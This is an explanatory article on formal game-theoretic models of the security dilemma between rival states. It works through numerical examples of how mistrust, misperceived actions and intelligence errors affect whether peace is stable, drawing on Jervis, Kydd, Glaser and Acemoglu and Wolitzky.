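# Misperceived intentions and the stability of peace in security dilemmas

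## The security dilemma as a game

In a security dilemma, the steps one party takes for its own safety make another party feel less safe. The second party responds with steps of its own, the first sees those as a threat, and the two can end up in an arms race or a war that neither wanted. Scholars of international relations first described the problem between states, and later applied the idea to ethnic groups and other rivals with no authority above them to keep the peace. Political scientists and economists have since modeled it as a formal game, which requires them to specify what each side wants, observes and believes.

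### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a security dilemma goes back at least to Thucydides, who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. The term dates from 1950, when the political scientist John Herz used it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* to describe the situation of groups that live side by side without belonging to any higher unity. Each group fears attack and so gathers power, which makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Herz called this the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

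Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, reached much the same idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published in 1950, he observed that people in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins, while historians writing much later often find that both sides were partly in the right and that a "terrible predicament" had set them against each other. Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that Herz thought fear created a structure in which groups must "kill or perish", whereas Butterfield traced the fear to the inability of people who know they mean no harm to grasp why anyone should be afraid of them. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming this mutual suspicion, but Herz believed that leaders who understood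 the dilemma could soften it.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) broke the idea into parts that could be analysed separately. He pointed out that bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but states rarely have such harmless means of protection. He gave the example of the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because Germany did intend its navy as an instrument against Britain, but the British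 often overlooked what the Germans knew very well, that in any quarrel German trade and colonies were at the mercy of the British fleet.

### The payoffs

In the simplest version of the game each of two players picks one of two actions. The dovish action, D, stands for restraint; the hawkish action, H, stands for arming, attacking or racing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a handbook chapter that brings these models together, give a player who prefers mutual restraint to everything else the following payoffs:

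| | Other plays D | Other plays H |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays D** | 1 | −l |
| **Plays H** | g | 0 |

A player gets g, the first-strike advantage, by playing H against an opponent's D, and loses l, the second-strike disadvantage, by playing D against an opponent's H. The two conditions are l > 0 and g < 1.

Setting mutual peace to 1 and mutual conflict to 0 only fixes a scale. Suppose that mutual peace is worth 10 to a state, mutual conflict 2, striking first 6 and suffering a first strike −6. Subtracting 2 from each figure and dividing by 8, the gap between peace and conflict, gives g = 0.5 and l = 1, which serve as the running example. If peace were worth 18 and nothing else changed, the same arithmetic would give g = 0.25 and l = 0.5, so both reasons for playing H weaken when peace is worth more.

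When g is below 1, a player who expects the other to play D does best by playing D (getting 1 rather than g), and a player who expects H does best by playing H (getting 0 rather than −l). Game theorists call this a coordination game, specifically a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare, which is worth less, on his own. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare. In this story a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, so g equals 0. Jervis ranks being armed while others are disarmed above an arms race and below mutual disarmament, which puts g between 0 and 1, as in the running example.

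If g is above 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. H now gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so in a single play two rational players both choose it, although both would be better off with D. Fear plays no part in this choice, because even a player certain of the other's restraint would attack. In the stag hunt, that certainty would bring peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reserve the name "security dilemma" for the coordination game but note that some authors use it for games like the prisoner's dilemma. Jervis worked with both, because players who expect to repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely may also find restraint worthwhile.

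It can be hard to tell from the evidence which of the two games a pair of rivals is playing. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson weighed up a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. Nicholson concluded that the balance favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. In the notation above, Nicholson filled in g, −l and 0 but left out the 1. Without it, nobody can tell whether g was below 1, that is, whether Britain would have been content to leave the line unbuilt if it had trusted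 Russia to do the same.

The same uncertainty arises in much larger cases. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis argues that the fundamental question to ask about most foreign policy disputes is whether hostility reflects a real conflict of interests or is at least partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls being astonished to learn that Jervis thought the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War, which looks like the obvious example of one.

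Jervis also listed conditions that make cooperation more likely: a smaller loss from being exploited (smaller l), a smaller gain from exploiting the other side (smaller g), a wider gap between peace and conflict (which shrinks both l and g), and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. He thought the fear of exploitation drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive a surprise has time to wait to see what its rival does, so a small l can change the order of play as well as the payoffs.

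### Types, priors and signals

The payoffs so far belong to what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a normal type. The other type in their game, the bad type, always takes H, as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, similarly distinguishes "insecure" states from "greedy" ones. He notes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but the answer is less simple for an insecure one, because measures meant to deter it may also frighten it.

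Each player knows its own type but has to guess the other's. Its prior, also called its mistrust and written μ, is the probability it assigns to the other being bad before play begins. In the running example μ = 0.1 on both sides, so each player thinks there is a one in ten chance that the other will play H regardless. The solution of the game is the same whether the prior is the true frequency of bad types or merely a suspicion. It does depend on the prior being common knowledge, which means that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

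Fixed types are a considerable simplification. One difficulty Jervis raised about peace among satisfied states was that minds change and new leaders come to power, so a state that supports the status quo today may not do so later. A modeller can include some of that risk in μ, but fixed types rule out a player turning bad halfway through the game.

A signal is whatever a player observes about the other's move. In the sequential version of the game player 1 acts first, and player 2 sees a signal that reads D or H before replying. A hawkish action always shows up as H. A dovish action shows up as H with probability π, the rate of misperception. Bayes' rule then fixes how far player 2 should revise its mistrust. If normal first movers play D, the probability that player 1 is bad after an H signal is

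μ / (μ + (1 − μ)π).

If μ = 0.1 and, for illustration, π = 0.1, then 10 of every 100 first movers are bad, and player 2 receives an H signal from all 10. The other 90 are normal and play D, but player 2 misreads 9 of them as playing H. Only 10 of the 19 H signals therefore come from bad types, so a single H signal raises mistrust from 0.1 to about 0.53. A D signal lowers it to zero because bad types never play D.

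Booth and Wheeler describe the predicament of real decision makers in two steps that closely match the game. Decision makers first face a "dilemma of interpretation" over what the other side is up to, which corresponds to revising μ, and then a "dilemma of response" over how to react, which corresponds to choosing between D and H. Booth and Wheeler add that once a government has decided its rival is a definite threat (μ = 1), it no longer faces a security dilemma, only a strategic challenge.

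### Equilibrium

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each type, in which every type does best given its beliefs and the others' strategies. In the simultaneous game, where both players choose at once, "everyone plays H" is always an equilibrium, because a normal player who is sure to meet H gets 0 from H and −1 from D. In the running example, "normal types play D" is also an equilibrium. A normal player who expects this gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from D, and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45 from H. With enough mistrust, H would give the higher payoff.

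So the same payoffs and beliefs support both peace and war, and the equilibrium concept alone is not enough to predict which will occur.

When players move in turn, theorists usually require more than a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Such an equilibrium allows a player to plan a foolish response to an event that never occurs in it, since the plan doesn't affect the player's payoff. Sequential equilibrium requires each player's plan to be the best available, given the player's beliefs, at every point where the player might have to act, including points that play should never reach. Those beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies and make sense as the result of tiny slips in play wherever it does not. Suppose that player 2 expects everyone to choose H but then sees a D signal. Only a normal player that chose D can have produced the signal, so sequential equilibrium requires player 2 to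 answer with D.

### Designing such a game

Anyone who models a particular rivalry this way has to specify who moves and in what order, what is hidden, what each side observes and with what error, and who can tell that an error has occurred. The versions that Acemoglu and Wolitzky study differ in just these respects.

| Version | Who moves | What is hidden | What the players observe | Who can tell that an error occurred |
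|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Both at once | Types | Nothing before choosing | No errors arise |
| Sequential | Player 1, then player 2 | Types and player 1's true action | Player 2 sees a signal, wrong with probability π after D | Irrelevant, since player 1 does not move again |
| Repeated, public signals | The players take turns at moving first | Types and true actions | Both see the signal | The first mover |
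| Repeated, private signals | The players take turns at moving first | Types, true actions and what the other has seen | Only the second mover sees the signal | Neither player |

The last column is the easiest to neglect. If a first mover plays D and then sees a public H signal, it knows that its rival has misread it. If the signal is private, the first mover does not know what its rival saw, and the rival does not know what the first mover did, so neither can spot the mistake.

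The naval case shows that the other columns also require considerable judgement. A modeller could classify the British fleet as H, since it really could strangle German trade, or as a D that Berlin took for H. The fleet belongs under H if it in fact left Germany worse off, in which case the trouble lies in payoffs and motives, but under D with a positive π if it only looked threatening. Booth and Wheeler doubt that anyone can safely separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, because a shield becomes part of an attack when its owner also carries a sword. If they are right, many real cases will not fit clearly under either H or D.

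Acemoglu and Wolitzky also assume that a peaceful move can be mistaken for a hostile one, but never the reverse. This simplifies the algebra and suits the study of needless wars, but it leaves out secret arming, where a hostile move is mistaken for a peaceful one.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate three kinds of imperfect information and illustrate them with Athens and Sparta.

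**Mistrust** is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Sparta does not know whether the leaders of Athens want to dominate the Peloponnese, or how strong the Athenian navy is. Insurers face the same problem when they cannot tell which applicants are bad risks.

**Misperception** is imperfect observation of an adversary's actions. For example, a junior Athenian commander acts more aggressively than his leaders wanted, and Sparta mistakes this for Athenian policy. An employer who sees a worker's results but not their effort has a similar problem.

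**Misunderstanding** is uncertainty about what an adversary has perceived, or about how far it now trusts you. For example, Athens enlarges its navy and thinks this preserves the status quo. It assumes Sparta agrees, but Sparta sees aggression. Here the players need higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what the other side believes, including what it believes about them.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "misperception" only for errors about what a rival has *done*. In ordinary English, the word might reasonably also cover misleading evidence about what a rival *wants*, such as a forged statement of its war aims.

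Everyday talk of "misperceived intentions" does not distinguish between mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding. When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, they write, most Americans saw the trip as consistent with the status quo, while China saw a significant escalation. Someone who says that Beijing misperceived American intentions might mean mistrust, where Chinese leaders suspect Washington of wanting to detach Taiwan for good, or misperception, where they mistook a visit within existing policy for a change of policy. If Washington failed to realise how they had interpreted the visit, there was also a misunderstanding. Evidence about long-term aims addresses mistrust, closer observation of conduct addresses misperception, and a way to find out how the other side interpreted an event addresses misunderstanding.

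Jervis's vocabulary adds to the confusion, because his best-known book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, deals more with psychological factors and what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call mistrust than with errors in observing actions. Jervis (1976) argued that one state's search for security makes others insecure and sets off a spiral, which leaders' inflexible images of themselves and their opponents make worse. The spiral requires no mistake in reasoning, and Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calls the security dilemma the "rational foundation" of Jervis's model. The inflexible images are not part of that foundation. Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and distinguishes three types with different causes and solutions.

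A 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty illustrates the psychological part. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had any cause to fear the treaty. Jervis reads this as a failure of empathy, in which a statesman assumes that his own peaceful aims are obvious and so takes every objection as proof of aggressive intent. A normal player in the game above cannot make this mistake, because it knows exactly how much the other side mistrusts it. Modeling Acheson would require allowing beliefs to depart from the evidence, which is a separate problem from mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding.

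### What "stable" can mean

Saying that peace between two such parties is stable can mean three things. The weakest is that a peaceful equilibrium exists, meaning that if each normal player expects D from the other's normal type, neither gains by switching to H. The running example passes this test comfortably, 0.8 against 0.45.

A stronger claim is that peace survives small doubts. To test this, the analyst adds a little uncertainty to the game, for instance about what the other side has seen or believes, and checks whether the peaceful equilibrium still exists. A comfortable margin in the original game does not guarantee that it will, because in that game each side knows the other's level of trust.

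The third claim is that conflict is rare and short. Suppose that μ = 0.1 is the true frequency of bad types and that the two players' types are independent. Then 81 pairs in 100 consist of two normal players. The other 19 contain at least one bad type, so hawkish moves occur in them even if every normal player chooses D. Two normal players may also fight if they settle into the equilibrium in which everyone plays H. Mutual deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects retaliation, can be stable or unstable in the same three senses.

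Authors who seem to disagree about stability are sometimes answering different questions, but they do disagree directly about the third question. Andrew Kydd, who formalised the spiral model, analysed a game played once and concluded that tragic spirals between security seekers probably make up a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when the same parties meet repeatedly.

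## Doubt about the other side's motives

Kydd's claim is about how often two parties that both want peace end up fighting. This is simplest to study in the simultaneous game, because only the players' types are hidden.

### How much suspicion peace can withstand

Take a normal player who expects the other's normal type to choose D, and who thinks the other is bad with probability μ. Its expected payoffs are

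D: (1 − μ) × 1 + μ × (−l)

H: (1 − μ) × g + μ × 0

D is at least as good as H when (1 − μ)(1 − g) ≥ μl. The left side is what a player throws away by attacking a peaceful rival, 1 − g, multiplied by the chance that the rival is peaceful. The right side is the loss from showing restraint towards a bad rival, multiplied by the chance of meeting one. Solving for μ gives the most mistrust that peace can withstand:

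μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

With g = 0.5 and l = 1, the cutoff is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, so the running example's suspicion of 0.1 is well below it. If peace were worth 18 instead of 10 on the original scale, the cutoff would rise to 0.6. If the first-strike advantage rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoff would fall to 1/11, or about 0.09, and a suspicion of 0.1 would exceed it. Raising l from 1 to 5 instead would have the same effect. Peace between two rivals can therefore break down even if neither becomes more suspicious, for instance because a new weapon rewards surprise.

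For peace to hold, each player's doubt about the other must be below the cutoff. Suppose everyone knows player 1 is normal, but player 1 thinks there is a 0.4 chance that player 2 is bad. Even if player 2's normal type shows restraint, player 1 expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from restraint (D) and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from arming (H), so it arms. Player 2 has no doubts about player 1's motives, but it knows how much player 1 mistrusts it, so it expects player 1 to arm and arms too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that peace requires mutual trust. Even if a government proves its good faith to its rival, its own doubts about the rival can still start a conflict.

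When mistrust is below the cutoff, peace is possible but not guaranteed. A player's best choice depends on the total chance that the rival plays H, whether because the rival is bad or because it is normal but frightened. In the running example, bad types contribute 0.1 to that chance. If a player also expects more than about 26% of normal rivals to arm, the total passes 1/3 and the player does best by arming too. Universal conflict therefore remains an equilibrium below the cutoff, and it is the only equilibrium above it.

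Acemoglu and Wolitzky name past violence as a common source of mistrust. They cite Rohner and colleagues, who found that exposure to ethnic conflict in Uganda in the early 2000s reduced people's general trust and strengthened their ethnic identity. They also cite Nunn and Wantchekon, who found lower trust today among members of ethnic groups that slave traders had raided heavily. These studies support the idea that conflict breeds mistrust, but they measure trust in people at large, not the probability one party assigns to a particular rival being bad, so they cannot show how close any two rivals are to the cutoff.

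### Reports about the other side's type

Governments also gather intelligence about what their rivals want. Kydd included this in his account of the spiral, first in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) and later in the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Before the game begins, each side receives a private report on the other's type. The rival does not send the report or know its contents.

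Suppose each report is wrong with probability ε, with ε = 0.1 in the running example. Of every 100 rivals, 10 are bad, and 9 of those produce an alarming report. The other 90 are normal, and 9 of those produce an alarming report by mistake. An alarming report therefore raises mistrust from 0.1 to 0.5, well above the cutoff, and a normal player who receives one plays H. A reassuring report lowers mistrust to about 0.01. A normal rival may also play H after a false alarm about the player, so the total chance of meeting H is about 0.11. This is below 1/3, so the player plays D. Heeding the reports is therefore an equilibrium.

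As before, 8,100 of every 10,000 pairs consist of two normal players, and the other 1,900 include at least one bad player. A pair counts as in conflict if at least one side plays H.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between two normal players | 1,539 | 161 |
| Conflicts involving a bad player | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Share of conflicts between two normal players | 45% | 8% |

Better information removes false alarms but does not change the number of bad types. This is the reasoning behind Kydd's claim about tragic spirals, and it also affects what an outsider should conclude from a war. Before any conflict, the chance that a pair contains a bad type is 19%. After a conflict breaks out, that chance is 55% with the poorer reports and 92% with the better ones. Kydd similarly argues in the book that trustworthy states do sometimes end up in conflict, but that seeing a conflict should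 make us more inclined to think the states involved are untrustworthy. He applies this to the Cold War and argues that most of the mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a conflict. If a conflict requires both sides to play H, two normal players fight only when both receive false alarms. Their share of conflicts then drops to 4.5% at ε = 0.1 and to about 0.04% at ε = 0.01. That definition suits a long arms race better than a surprise attack, which needs only one aggressor.

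The share of conflicts that are tragic, meaning between normal players, depends as much on how rare bad types are as on how often reports are wrong. If only one player in 100 is bad, reports that are wrong 1% of the time still leave about half of all conflicts (counted the first way) between normal players. The tragic share stays small only if the error rate is well below the frequency of bad types. Kydd's claim is therefore weakest in a world of mostly peaceful states, which is also where a tragic spiral would be the greatest waste. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's separate objection concerns repeated encounters.

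Inaccurate intelligence reports can be worse than none. Without reports, normal players in the running example can all play D and expect 0.8 each. With reports that are wrong 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), their expected payoff falls to about 0.68, because they lose more from false alarms that break the peace than they gain from protection against bad rivals. With a 1% error rate, the expected payoff is about 0.88. At ε = 0.1, normal players would do better if they could all agree to ignore the reports, but any player who received an alarming report would want to break the agreement.

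*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* also deals with what a state should conclude when its rival starts to build weapons. In the model, states are either security seekers or greedy, and either trusting or fearful. Kydd needed the second distinction because a fearful security seeker may arm just as a greedy state does. In one equilibrium, trusting security seekers reveal what they are by not building, while fearful ones build. If all 10 bad rivals in the example above build, and 9 of the 90 normal ones build after a false alarm, then seeing a rival build raises mistrust to about 0.53. An H signal had the same effect in the earlier illustration, but here the observer sees the move correctly and cannot tell whether the motive was fear or greed.

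Kydd's model gives formal support to the view that a spiral can occur without psychological bias. Bias may still contribute to actual spirals, but growing suspicion during an arms race is not enough to prove that it did.

### Reassurance by taking a risk

So far each side has gathered its evidence independently, but in Kydd's 2000 reassurance game the players can supply evidence through their own conduct. They play the simultaneous game twice and see each other's first move before making the second. The payoffs in the first round are multiplied by a factor α, and the second round has full stakes. A small α might represent a minor arms agreement before a major one.

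A bad player in this game may choose D in the first round to exploit its rival in the second, so the game needs separate payoffs for it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use a version in which the hostile type has the same payoffs as the benign type, except that the payoffs for mutual restraint and for exploiting a peaceful rival are swapped. In the running example, a bad player would get 1 from playing H against D and 0.5 from mutual restraint. Like a normal player, it loses 1 by playing D against H.

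Suppose mistrust rises to 0.8, far above the one-round cutoff of 1/3, and each side would take a first-round D as proof of a normal type and a first-round H as proof of a bad one. The table gives each type's expected payoff over both rounds.

| First-round stakes (α) | Normal, opening with D | Normal, opening with H | Bad, opening with D | Bad, opening with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
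| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

When the first-round stakes are 0.1, both types prefer to open with D. The bad type gives up very little by pretending to be normal, so opening with D does not reveal a player's type. At full stakes, neither type risks D. At 0.25, only the normal type opens with D. A normal player who does so expects to lose 0.15 in the first round, because its rival is probably bad, but has a 0.2 chance of finding a normal partner and gaining full peace, worth 1, in the second. Its expected total is 0.05, compared with 0.025 from opening with H. A bad player who opens with D has the same 0.2 chance of gaining 1 in the second round, but it gives up the chance to exploit a normal rival in the first, so it does better by attacking immediately.

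Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the normal player's willingness to open with D by its option value. Opening with D lets the player choose peace later with a normal partner and H with a bad one, while opening with H commits the player to conflict with both.

Theorists call an opening move of this kind a costly signal, meaning an action that only one type is willing to take. The cost here is a risk, since a normal player who meets another normal player loses nothing and also gains from the first round. A message without that risk is cheap talk, which a bad type would send as readily as a normal one. Kydd had already noted in 1997 that a concession must carry a moderate risk, because an aggressor will readily copy one that has no military importance.

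With these payoffs, the first move separates the types when

(1 − μ) / (0.5 + 0.5μ) ≤ α ≤ (1 − μ) / (1.5μ − 0.5)

for any μ above 1/3. The upper limit exceeds the lower one whenever μ is less than 1. This is the sense in which Kydd could write, in a passage that Yoder and Haynes quote, that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range shrinks quickly. At a mistrust of 0.5 it runs from about 0.67 to 2, at 0.8 from 0.22 to 0.29, and at 0.9 only from 0.105 to 0.118. Deeply suspicious rivals have to start small, and they also have to judge the stakes very accurately, including what the issue is worth to the other side.

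The result also depends on what each type has to lose. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) states the general condition that trustworthy players must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Suppose a bad player loses only 0.5, rather than 1, from playing D against H. At a mistrust of 0.8, it would then pretend to be peaceful at any stakes below 0.4, while a normal player refuses to risk D above 0.29, so no level of stakes separates them. A powerful aggressor that could easily absorb a betrayal might fit this case.

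Even when the separating equilibrium exists, the players may not reach it, because another equilibrium, in which everyone plays H in both rounds, exists at every level of trust and stakes. Kydd (and later Yoder and Haynes) set this second equilibrium aside because they think it unrealistic that players who trust each other enough would settle on conflict when they could have peace. That judgement about how people coordinate doesn't follow from the payoffs.

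### Whether states can know each other's motives

Offensive realists, scholars in the school of international relations associated with John Mearsheimer, hold that governments can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so must prepare for the worst. They also doubt that costly signals help real states, because of a "Goldilocks problem". A frightened state finds a reassuring gesture too dangerous to make, but if it feels safe enough to make one, an aggressor in its position could make the same gesture, so the gesture would not reveal its intentions.

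Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it wants. A government planning aggression has reason to look harmless, and a peaceful one may act tough to deter attackers. Motives can also change, a problem Jervis had raised about peace among satisfied states. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as Rosato's article, and earlier work by Glaser and Kydd contains answers to both parts of the objection.

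Kydd answers the problem of concealment with the reassurance game, in which bad types can pretend to be good but, at the right stakes, choose not to. Yoder and Haynes add that offensive realists undermine their own position when they describe states as rational but expect them to disregard good evidence. These arguments defeat the claim that credible signals cannot exist, but they do not show that leaders would recognise one. Yoder and Haynes accept that offensive realism might survive as a description of how people actually think. The right stakes are also hard to find in practice when mistrust is high, because the range that works is then narrow.

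*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) summarizes Glaser's position on the risk of change: uncertainty about motives complicates matters, but it does not by itself lead to the offensive realists' grim predictions. The cutoff shows why. Suppose that a partner has proved itself normal but has a one in ten chance of turning bad before the next round. The other side then faces the same choice as in the running example, where peace is worth the risk as long as it expects a partner that has stayed normal to show restraint. Restraint would be a mistake only if the chance of change were above one in three. The prospect of change does make reassurance less rewarding, since the trust it builds may not last.

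Kydd and Rosato also disagree about the end of the Cold War, which Kydd treats as a case of reassurance. In his later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato argues that the states involved remained acutely uncertain about each other, as in several other supposed cases of mutual trust. Such uncertainty is compatible with Kydd's account, which requires only that mistrust fell far enough for cooperation to be worth the risk. But his account does conflict with Rosato's further claim that the states kept competing for security because of this uncertainty.

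Much of the disagreement is about the size of l. If misplaced trust could destroy a state, l might be 50 rather than 1. The cutoff would then be about 1%, and hardly any rival could offer that much assurance. But l is the loss from misplaced trust relative to the gap between peace and conflict. Where conflict would be ruinous, as between nuclear powers, that gap is enormous, so l may be modest even though the absolute loss is terrible. A state that prepares for the worst case accounts for the danger of trusting a bad rival but ignores the harm of fighting a normal one.

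## A peaceful move mistaken for a hostile one

In many rivalries, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sequential game, one side acts first and the other must interpret that move before responding. In the game, an H signal is a sign of a hostile move, but a dovish move also produces one with probability π.

False alarms resemble the mistaken intelligence reports in Kydd's model, but those reports arrive regardless of what a state does. Here, player 1's choice affects what its rival sees. If player 1 shows restraint, the rival sees this with probability 1 − π and then knows that player 1 is normal.

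### How the second mover reads an alarm

A normal player 2 answers a D signal with D. After an alarm, if normal first movers play D, its suspicion rises to the level that Bayes' rule gave earlier:

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)π)

In the running example, 100 of every 1,000 first movers are bad, and all of them set off an alarm. The other 900 are normal, but with an error rate of 5%, 45 of them set off a false alarm. So 100 of the 145 alarms are genuine, and one alarm raises Player 2's estimate of the chance that the first mover is bad from 10% to about 69%. Player 2 then expects 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38 from D and 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.16 from H, so it escalates.

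Player 2 is in the same position after an alarm as a player in the simultaneous game, so the same cutoff applies: it plays D only if its suspicion is at or below 1/3. The more false alarms there are, the less each one proves. Setting the formula equal to the cutoff and solving for π shows that player 2 does best to ignore alarms when

π ≥ μl / ((1 − μ)(1 − g))

which comes to about 0.22 in the running example. At that error rate, 200 of the 900 normal first movers set off false alarms, and only one alarm in three is genuine.

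### What the first mover can expect

Suppose player 2 answers alarms with H. If player 1 plays H, player 2 always notices and always answers, so player 1 gets 0. If it plays D, it gets 1 when player 2 is normal and reads the move correctly, and −l otherwise. With μ now standing for player 1's mistrust of player 2, the expected payoffs are

D: (1 − μ)[(1 − π) × 1 + π × (−l)] + μ × (−l)

H: 0

D is at least as good as H when

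μ ≤ (1 − π(1 + l)) / ((1 + l)(1 − π))

This is the sequential cutoff, which with l = 1 is 0.5 if signals are perfect and about 0.47 if 5% of dovish moves set off false alarms. In the running example, player 1's mistrust is only 0.1 and it expects a payoff of 0.71 from D, so it shows restraint even though it knows that one dovish move in twenty will be misread and bring retaliation.

If player 2 ignores alarms, player 1 faces the same choice as in the simultaneous game, and plays D if its mistrust is at most 1/3. Combining the two players' choices gives four kinds of equilibrium.

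| Equilibrium | Normal player 1 | Normal player 2, after an alarm | When it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | D | D | Player 1's mistrust and player 2's suspicion after an alarm are both below the simultaneous cutoff |
| Escalatory | D | H | Player 2's suspicion after an alarm is above the simultaneous cutoff, and player 1's mistrust is below the sequential cutoff |
| Conflictual | H | H | Player 1's mistrust is above the sequential cutoff |
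| Mixed | Usually D, sometimes H | Sometimes D, sometimes H | Player 2's suspicion after an alarm is below the simultaneous cutoff, and player 1's mistrust lies between the two cutoffs |

In the escalatory equilibrium two normal players usually stay at peace, but a false alarm sets them fighting.

The mixed equilibrium arises, for example, when player 2 has only a 2% suspicion of player 1, player 1 has a 40% suspicion of player 2, and the error rate is 10%. If normal first movers always played D, an alarm would raise player 2's suspicion only to about 17%, so player 2 would ignore alarms. But player 1 would then prefer to attack, since a normal rival would never answer and player 1 would expect 0.3 from H and 0.2 from D. If player 2 always answered alarms, a normal player 1 would never attack, and player 2 would have no reason to answer. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. A normal player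 1 attacks about 3% of the time, just often enough that player 2 is willing to answer some alarms. Player 2 answers about 56% of them, which leaves player 1 indifferent between H and D.

### Why taking turns can favour peace

In the simultaneous game, universal conflict is always an equilibrium because a player who expects H cannot change its rival's mind. Moving first gives it a way to do so. In the running example, with a 5% error rate, if player 1 shows restraint, player 2 will probably do the same, whatever it expected beforehand. This eliminates the conflictual equilibrium and leaves only the escalatory one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with an earlier result by Lagunoff and Matsui, who found that players in a repeated coordination game must play the good equilibrium when they choose at different times.

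Turn-taking can also make peace possible between parties too suspicious to keep it when they move simultaneously. Suppose each side's mistrust is 0.4. When both move at once, a player who expects restraint from a normal rival gets 0.2 from D and 0.3 from H, so peace is impossible. When they take turns with a 5% error rate, player 1 expects 0.14 from D and 0 from H. The risk of a false alarm lowers its payoff from D by 0.06, but it no longer gains anything by attacking because its rival is certain to respond.

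The same comparison works for any payoffs. When a normal player 2 starts answering alarms, player 1 loses π(1 + l) on average from playing D, because a misreading turns a payoff of 1 into −l. It loses g from playing H, because the rival no longer lets the attack pass. The second loss is larger when

π < g / (1 + l)

and the sequential cutoff is then higher than the simultaneous one. In the running example this holds for error rates below 25%. Above that, the fear of a misreading outweighs the benefit, and the cutoff is lower than if both had moved at once.

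The first-strike advantage, g, does not affect the sequential cutoff, because player 1 does not gain g when player 2 retaliates. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 makes peace impossible in the simultaneous version of the running example, but in the sequential version, with an error rate of 5%, player 1 still expects 0.71 from D and 0 from H. This result requires that player 2 survive the first strike and still be able to retaliate. If a surprise attack could disarm player 2, H would again yield something close to g, and the danger that Jervis saw in weapons that reward surprise would return.

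Who moves first also matters. Suppose one party is known to be normal but thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is bad. If they move simultaneously, they fight. If the suspected party moves first, with a 5% error rate, and is normal, it expects a payoff of 0.9 from D because it has no doubts about its rival. It therefore shows restraint, and 19 times in 20 this convinces its rival that it is normal. If the suspicious party has to move first, its mistrust of 0.6 exceeds the cutoff of 0.47 and it plays H. Peace needs trust on both sides in the simultaneous game, but in the sequential game a trusting first mover can be enough, however suspicious the second mover is, provided errors are rare.

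### Why middling signals are the most dangerous

In the running example, better observation makes conflict less likely only over part of the range. The payoffs below are those a normal player expects before it knows the other player's type.

| Error rate (π) | Suspicion after an alarm | Player 2's reply to an alarm | Chance that two normal players clash | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
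| 0 | 100% | H | 0% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 69% | H | 5% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 36% | H | 20% | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 27% | D | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

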